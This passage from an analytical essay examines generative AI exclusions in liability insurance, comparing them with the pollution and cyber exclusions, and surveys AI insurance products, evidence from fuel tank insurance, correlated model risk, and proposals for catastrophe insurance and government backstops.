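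ISO softened the pollution clause with exceptions for hostile fires and building heating equipment, but its AI forms have no exceptions. The AI forms also lack the word "alleged", which ISO included in the assault and human trafficking exclusions in the same filing. A policyholder could argue that ISO left the word out on purpose, though an insurer would reply that the duty to defend depends on the complaint's allegations anyway.

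The 1986 exclusion was part of the standard policy, while each insurer decides whether to attach an AI endorsement and to which customers. So two builders with the same basic policy may have different cover, and a builder with some bargaining power may get the endorsement removed.

### A contractor's estimate

In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes applies the ISO wording to a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. Rosanes writes that a later claim on that project could fall within the exclusion, because a connection to AI triggers it regardless of how much of the work AI touched. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace that did the underlying research, adds the condition that the AI-assisted work has to contribute to the claim.

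That condition decides most cases. Suppose the contractor uses a chatbot only to price a deck, a carpenter leaves a railing loose, and a visitor falls. The claim should stay covered because the estimate did not cause the fall. An insurer might argue that the contractor would never have won the job without the estimate, but the same could be said of the contractor's telephone, and even a loose reading of "arising out of" requires a more substantial causal connection.

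Suppose that the estimate included a list of materials, the chatbot chose beams that were too light, and the deck collapsed. The exclusion probably applies, even though the contractor should have checked the list. The case is harder if the estimate allowed too few hours, so the crew rushed and nobody tightened the railing. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, says that AI does not necessarily have to be the only cause for the exclusion to apply, and that the dispute may be over whether the connection was close enough. Courts in the states that read "arising out of" most broadly might apply the exclusion to the rushed job, but courts in other states probably would not.

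The outcome also depends on which form the insurer attached. CG 40 48 does not exclude bodily injury, so it could not affect the visitor's claim. CG 35 08 would apply only if the contractor had bought the separate coverage part it amends.

Insurers will also find AI harder to spot than pollution. Someone poisoned by fumes sues over the fumes, but the visitor would sue over a badly built deck, probably without knowing that a chatbot was involved. The duty to defend depends on the complaint, so the insurer would usually have to start paying for the defence. To avoid paying damages, it would have to prove the chatbot's part in the collapse. CSIS raises the opposite problem with Berkley's wording. Since "alleged" use is enough, a defendant could lose its cover because of a plaintiff's weak assertion about AI. But plaintiffs generally want an insurer to pay them, so they have a reason to leave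 AI out of the complaint.

### Was pollution the model?

No drafter of an AI exclusion has publicly named the pollution clause as a source. Jones Day, a firm that advises policyholders, writes that insurers are countering AI risks much as they attempted to do with "pollution and cyber risks", but it is describing insurers' strategy rather than the source of the wording.

The best textual evidence that the AI exclusions follow the pollution clause is in Berkley's form. Its title contains the word "Absolute", and its item on demands to investigate or respond to AI risks looks a lot like the part of the pollution clause about government clean-up orders. This is suggestive, but insurers reuse phrases from one exclusion to the next, and they had been calling other exclusions "absolute" for years. Berkley's form is also for a policy that covers managers, while the pollution clause is in the CGL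 policy. The AI forms that amend the CGL policy resemble the clause least.

Insurers asked for a way to exclude generative AI exposures, Verisk says in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Verisk says it based its definition of generative AI on sources from the government and the NAIC, the state insurance regulators' association, but Gale could not find an existing definition that closely resembled Verisk's.

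Most commentators compare the AI exclusions to "silent cyber" rather than to the pollution exclusion. Ordinary property and liability policies did not mention hacking losses, so they turned out to cover losses that nobody had priced. Insurers then added exclusions and sold cyber insurance separately. Lloyd's of London helped bring about this change with a 2019 bulletin requiring insurers to state clearly whether a policy covered cyber losses. Insurance Insider puts premiums in the separate cyber market at more than $15 billion. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this the "familiar playbook" for AI, and CSIS calls it the industry's dominant mental model. The law firm Fenwick agrees but sees the change happening faster and less uniformly for AI.

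The evidence for cyber as the source of the AI exclusions is much stronger than the evidence for pollution. But cyber is also an imperfect guide to what happens next. Insurance Insider argues that cyber losses come from distinct events such as a ransomware attack, while AI output becomes part of a company's own conduct, in the advice it gives or the people it hires. Harrington doubts that insurers have managed to separate even cyber from ordinary negligence. Lawyers will still cite the pollution cases on how far "arising out of" and a very broad definition can reach, whatever the drafters had in mind.

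### Arguments the pollution cases offer

No court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion by early December 2026. In an article that Carrier Management republished in July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, told Claims Journal that there was still no bellwether case. Law360's *3 Top CGL Rulings From The First Half Of 2026* covers social media addiction, sex trafficking and pollutants. McMullin expects the first disputes to arise under directors and officers or errors and omissions policies, so courts may interpret clauses like Berkley's before ISO's.

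Insurers can take most of their case from Florida, arguing that the policy defines the term and that judges should not replace that definition with their own idea of an AI risk. They can add that they never charged for the exposure. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker that CSIS quotes, says CGL insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". This second argument is weaker than it seems, because a CGL premium pays for cover against every cause of harm that the policy does not exclude, whether or not anyone modelled each cause separately.

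Policyholders will want a court to limit the AI exclusion to its traditional subject, as courts in Illinois and California did with the pollution exclusion, but AI has no traditional subject. When the Illinois court decided the furnace case, "environmental pollution" had been in ordinary use for decades and was the subject of many statutes. The nearest equivalent for generative AI might be false or infringing content. Lam's remark about "unique risks" could serve as evidence of the exclusion's purpose, but it is much weaker evidence than ISO's 1985 workbook.

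The compromise in the Washington sealant case, which makes the exclusion depend on whether the substance's toxicity caused the harm, transfers better to AI. If a shopper slips on a leaflet that a chatbot wrote, a blank sheet would have been just as slippery. A court could hold that an AI exclusion applies only if the content of the system's output caused the harm, which would leave the shopper's claim covered and still exclude the claim over the beams that were too light.

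Washington's rule about first causes could hurt policyholders in AI cases. In the water heater case, careless installation came before the gas, so the policy covered the claim. In an AI case, the wrong answer may come first and the careless failure to check it second. The policyholder would then have to argue that the chain began earlier, with the decision to rely on a chatbot.

Policyholder Pulse argues that a broad reading of the exclusions would "swallow" the cover, because AI will soon have some part in nearly everything a business does. This argument gets stronger every year. It is already strong against Berkley's definition, but weaker against CG 40 47, which still leaves many accidents covered. Policyholder Pulse thinks the argument may be most compelling for companies whose main business is AI, but Hawai‘i's judges were not persuaded when a gasoline seller complained that its products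 cover excluded the effects of burning gasoline.

What insurers tell regulators may matter again. PropertyCasualty360's commentary on the ISO forms says the CGL policy was never written with AI exposure in mind, and that the endorsements "clarify this intent". Insurers used nearly the same language about pollution in 1970, and New Jersey held it against them. But the commentary also says that adding an endorsement will generally reduce coverage, which the insurers of 1970 would not admit. If insurers have been equally frank in their filings, a court has little reason to hold them to a narrower exclusion than the one they wrote.

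That frankness helps policyholders with older policies. If adding the endorsement reduces cover, the policy without it was broader, and Policyholder Pulse advises businesses to examine their earlier policies carefully. The argument works for occurrence-based CGL policies but is less useful against Berkley's exclusion, because directors and officers policies usually cover claims made during the policy period.

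### Filings, approvals and actual use

CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Tokio Marine among those active.

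The most detailed figures come from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. By the end of July 2026, it had found 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions, covering the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The count omits insurers outside the state-approved market, so it probably understates the number of exclusions available.

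The 2,369 records are of form filings, not policies. An insurer that files the same form in thirty states creates at least thirty records, and may never attach the form to a policy. The records also cover filings for umbrella, package and professional policies, not only CGL. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), cites the same records, but they do not support its headline.

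Evidence that insurers are using the exclusions is patchy. AIG says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. In June Insurance Insider's sources did not often see the exclusions in use, and several said that falling prices made insurers reluctant to offer less cover than their competitors. In July Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted ISO's forms. By August the broker Gallagher was reporting that exclusions had started to appear in CGL policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, had predicted that 95 percent of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but that has not happened. ISO is still extending them, and Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* lists optional generative AI exclusions for businessowners and farm policies among its plans for 2026.

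In London, by contrast, the Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts model wordings for insurers at Lloyd's, was "waiting for an instruction" before producing an AI exclusion, David Powell of the association told Insurance Insider. He saw more interest in wording that states what a policy does cover.

Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, objects to broad AI exclusions altogether. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October 2026 that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI is only a new form of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. Lam's answer, in effect, is that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk may refuse to insure the customer at all. Marsh is paid to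 find cover for clients, so its position is no surprise, but the contractor's rushed crew is the sort of case Studer describes.

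## What excluding AI does to cover and to safety incentives

A contractor who cannot get an AI exclusion removed has to buy separate cover or carry the risk. Companies that handled chemicals or waste faced the same choice in the mid-1980s, and most ended up carrying it themselves.

### How long pollution cover took to come back

Separate pollution policies were already on sale when ISO wrote the 1986 exclusion. Since 1982, federal rules had required hazardous waste facilities to prove that they could pay for harm to third parties, and insurance was one way to meet the requirement. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) counted 35 insurers covering sudden pollution in 1982, 42 in 1984 and 31 in 1986; for gradual pollution, the counts were 7, 19 and 12. After 1984, the number of policies and the total amount of cover fell much more sharply than the number of insurers, and some of the remaining policies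 gave only nominal protection. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987) found only one insurer actively marketing pollution cover, up to about $12.5 million a year, although more than 100,000 companies handled hazardous substances.

Specialist cover shrank at about the time the general policy stopped covering pollution. Insurers told GAO that pollution had become uninsurable, because leaks at waste sites were almost certain to happen and so were hardly accidents, and because the new liability rules could make an insurer pay for damage its customer had not caused. Both objections apply as much to a specialist policy as to a general one, which helps explain why the exclusion did not quickly produce a replacement market.

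Five years later, little had improved for the riskiest buyers. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1994) found that 44 percent of the waste facilities surveyed had been refused insurance at least once in the previous decade. Companies that buried waste found insurance about as hard to get in 1991 as in 1986, and it cost about 29 percent more. More of them seemed to be buying "fronting" policies, which met the regulator's requirements but left the facility to bear the cost of a claim.

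The market eventually recovered. *Environmental Insurance and Reinsurance* (Vuono, Heidemann and Greer, 2020), a set of industry slides, puts the low point at a single insurer, AIG, in 1985. That is far below GAO's count for 1986, probably because the slides leave out insurers that offered only limited cover. On the slides' timeline, the number of insurers took about twenty years to return to its 1984 level. By 2020 there were again more than 40 insurers, collecting over $2 billion a year in premiums. IRMI's *The US Environmental Liability Insurance Market* attributes the growth to good results and better loss data. Insurance Journal's *Snapshot* (2026) reports that a large buyer can now combine several insurers to get $100 million of cover or more.

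### What happened when fuel tank owners had to buy insurance

The best evidence on whether pollution insurance reduces pollution comes from gas stations. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for a leak, normally with $1 million of cover. Few could buy it. GAO's *Insuring Underground Petroleum Tanks* reports that two firms had been selling nearly all the tank insurance in the country, and that one stopped in 1987. Many states therefore set up public funds, which paid for clean-ups in return for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank a year, whatever the tank's condition.

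Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records on about 236,000 tanks.

| | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
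|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal standards were forcing owners to replace old steel tanks, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's. Over eight years, that comes to more than 3,000 leaks avoided and about $400 million saved in clean-up costs.

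The private insurers achieved this mainly through their prices. Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A typical station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early, at an added cost of roughly $2,700. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, and the rest came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had been leakier.

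The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen in the same proportion as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5, and the extra improvement would be closer to 2,000 leaks than 3,000. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to protect their premiums. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for not reporting was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. They also wanted to see the result repeated in other states before anyone relied on it. Michigan later partly returned to public funding. According to *EPA Approves MI Underground Storage Tank (UST) Cleanup Fund* (2016), it opened a new public fund that normally requires the owner to pay the first $50,000.

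The study compares two kinds of insurance and includes no uninsured stations, so it cannot show that removing cover makes anyone more careful. For AI, the closest equivalent to the flat-fee fund is a general liability policy that does not mention AI, because a company pays the same premium whether or not anyone checks what its chatbot tells customers. Underwriters may not know how well their customers manage AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

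An AI exclusion ends that flat-priced cover. In Michigan, a private policy replaced the fund, and federal law required owners to buy one. But without a replacement, a company has to pay for its own AI mistakes, which gives it a good reason to be careful if it has the money, and a small firm may not. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that pollution fines lose their deterrent effect when small firms can escape them by going bankrupt. The same would be true of a damages claim against a three-person contractor with no cover for AI.

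### Many claims from one model

Pollution and AI are hard to insure for different reasons. Contamination could build up for decades before anyone noticed it, and CERCLA made liability for it retroactive. Many AI errors should come to light sooner, but insurers have few past claims to base prices on. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, found no published loss record for any of the AI insurance products they studied. The claims insurers do have may not help much, because the technology changes so quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

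The other difficulty is that many policyholders may rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. It should expect ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the total will be $18 million or less in about 99 years out of 100. If every claim comes from a fault in one shared model, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which would take a century to cover with premiums of $10 million a year.

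The real situation is somewhere in between, but even a little sharing makes a large difference:

| Source of each policyholder's 1% risk | Average yearly cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All from its own separate mistakes | $10 million | about $3 million |
| One-tenth from a fault that hits everyone | $10 million | about $31 million |
| All from a fault that hits everyone | $10 million | about $100 million |

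Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. The risk of many customers claiming at once is somewhat lower than that figure suggests, because customers use the same model for different work. A fault that makes a model misstate refund policies won't necessarily make it choose beams that are too light. Leung and colleagues give more plausible ways for one failure to affect many customers, such as an update that introduces errors on one type of question, a security hole in the supplier's systems, or a regulator ordering a model off the market. They consider such shared failures the clearest new problem for insurers among the 55 threats they examined. Policy limits cap what an insurer pays each customer, but not the number of customers who claim at once.

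This is a good argument for a narrow exclusion. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to sell much more AI cover, still advise them to exclude losses caused by the failure of an outside model supplier. The ISO and Berkley exclusions are much broader because they also exclude claims from one company's careless use of a model that works normally for everyone else. Insurers can pool those claims as they pool claims from any other kind of carelessness.

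### The AI insurance on sale

A small market now sells policies that expressly cover AI. Several of the sellers are managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while other insurers carry the risk. Leung and colleagues list these among the main products, as of May 2026:

| Seller | What it covers | Started | Limit listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armilla | liability for model errors and agent failures | April 2025 | $25 million |
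| AIUC (Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) | liability for AI agents, linked to an audit | July 2025 | $50 million |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | January 2026 | none |
| Munich Re's aiSure | a seller's guarantee that its AI will perform | 2018 | none |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | March 2026 | none |

Under Munich Re's product, unlike the others, a company that sells an AI system promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re pays if the system falls short. This helps a customer whose fraud detector gets worse as fraudsters change their methods, but it does not replace general liability cover for a builder whose deck collapses.

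Businesses seem to want this insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over 90 percent of business leaders wanted cover designed for the most advanced AI. They think policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. Four of the paper's authors work for AIUC, which would benefit. For now, the largest limit in the table is half what a big buyer can assemble for pollution.

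Leung and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find the gaps in cover. They checked 55 ways AI can cause loss, from invented facts to deepfake fraud, against 26 insurance products: 14 that offer AI cover, six ordinary types such as cyber and directors' insurance, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, excluded, unclear, or having no public position, and settled disagreements by discussion. About two-thirds had no public position. Of the remaining 461, 53 percent were coded as covered, 28 percent as unclear and 20 percent as excluded.

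To reach the 53 percent, the coders marked a risk as covered if a seller's web page named it, whatever the policy itself might contain. Leung and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound and a measure of what insurers claim in public. Broad marketing language also raises a product's score. AIUC got credit for 44 of the 55 threats and Munich Re for 12, although Munich Re has been in the business seven years longer. The choice of products affects the results too, since more than half of the 26 exist specifically to cover AI and few businesses own one. The coders also counted ISO's exclusions as reaching only three threats, while acknowledging that a literal reading would catch many more.

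The gaps in cover are more informative than the percentages. No product covered losses from "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without permission, and several exclusions applied to it. This is a serious gap for an ordinary business, which may not know what its staff are using. No product covered an insurer's combined losses from a shared model. A companion study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly recorded AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy that Munich Re insures, but it appeared in none of the incidents. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent problem, but only three products covered it. Some of this mismatch may come from the records, because a gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

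AI developers take on a little of their customers' risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise in their contracts to protect customers against some claims, mainly over intellectual property. These promises are narrow because no supplier wants unlimited liability for what its customers do with a model.

### Compulsory insurance for catastrophes

None of these products is large enough to cover the worst cases, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or shutting down a power grid. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. If so, the new AI exclusions take away little catastrophe cover. The exclusions also apply mostly to businesses that use AI, while the precautions that would prevent a catastrophe are largely up to the few companies that build the most capable models.

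Trout proposes requiring those companies to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes. One specialist insurer would cover all of them, ideally a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A developer could not meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only that developer. Trout works for AIUC, though other organisations paid for the research.

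His case starts from the same problem as the small gas station. A developer that caused $100 billion of damage could not pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Competition makes this worse, because the companies that most underestimate the danger may move fastest and win. A premium turns a distant, uncertain cost into a yearly bill. He expects insurance to add less for small accidents, since customers already punish companies whose products fail.

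*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the model for this, nuclear power, in more detail. A single insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, covers reactor operators' liability to the public and sends engineers to inspect the plants. The operators also own a mutual insurer, whose members must join an industry safety body. That body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing its unheeded warnings to the board and the federal regulator. Trout argues that having one insurer is essential because, if several compete, each hopes that another will pay for safety research, and strict insurers lose customers to lenient ones.

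In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on the record of cyber insurance and are much more doubtful that insurers would make AI safer. Trout accepts that insurers have often failed to improve safety. Critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win business, failing to work together, and encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information.

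These failures are a good reason to expect little from the AI policies now on sale, which compete much as cyber policies do. They are weaker evidence against a single compulsory insurer, but that insurer would still need reliable predictors of loss to set useful prices. Tank insurers could use a tank's age and material, which predict whether it will leak and are hard for an owner to fake. AI insurers do not yet have anything so reliable. Trout and colleagues suggest using performance tests and "red teaming", in which experts attack a system to find its faults, but with so few claims, nobody knows how well the results predict losses. For catastrophes, there may never be enough claims to check. Nuclear insurers had the same difficulty and relied on engineering models instead, but reactors change far more slowly than AI models do.

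The hazardous waste rules also show how companies can satisfy an insurance requirement without getting much insurance. When cover became scarce, most landfill operators met the requirement by proving they had enough assets. Others bought fronting policies. In its 1991 survey, GAO found only one facility with insurance for the cost of closing down, and the insurer was the facility's own subsidiary. Trout's ban on pure captives would prevent that arrangement.

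### Who would pay for the largest losses

Even a mutual of all the large developers could run out of money. Leung and colleagues compare several ways to raise more. Insurers could form a pool, as they have for terrorism, though deciding who belongs in one is hard when nearly every business uses AI. Insurers could also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The trigger for a hurricane bond can be wind speed, but nobody has agreed on a trigger for AI, and an outage at a model supplier might cause huge insured losses or almost none.

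The last option is a government backstop, in which the state pays for losses above a certain size. CSIS has proposed a staged federal backstop. The usual precedent is terrorism insurance. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which Trout and colleagues say froze construction and grounded aircraft. They warn that if insurers withdrew in the same way after an AI catastrophe that caused $100 billion of direct damage, the catastrophe could cost the economy several trillion dollars. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last of these measures to arrive, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

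They also rate it the most likely to make companies careless, and recommend that insurers and policyholders keep a share of every loss. The fuel tank study supports the worry about carelessness. Michigan's original fund was a public guarantee at a flat price, and the state's tanks leaked more under it than after owners had to pay according to risk. A federal AI backstop that charged every developer the same fee, or no fee, would repeat that mistake with much larger losses.
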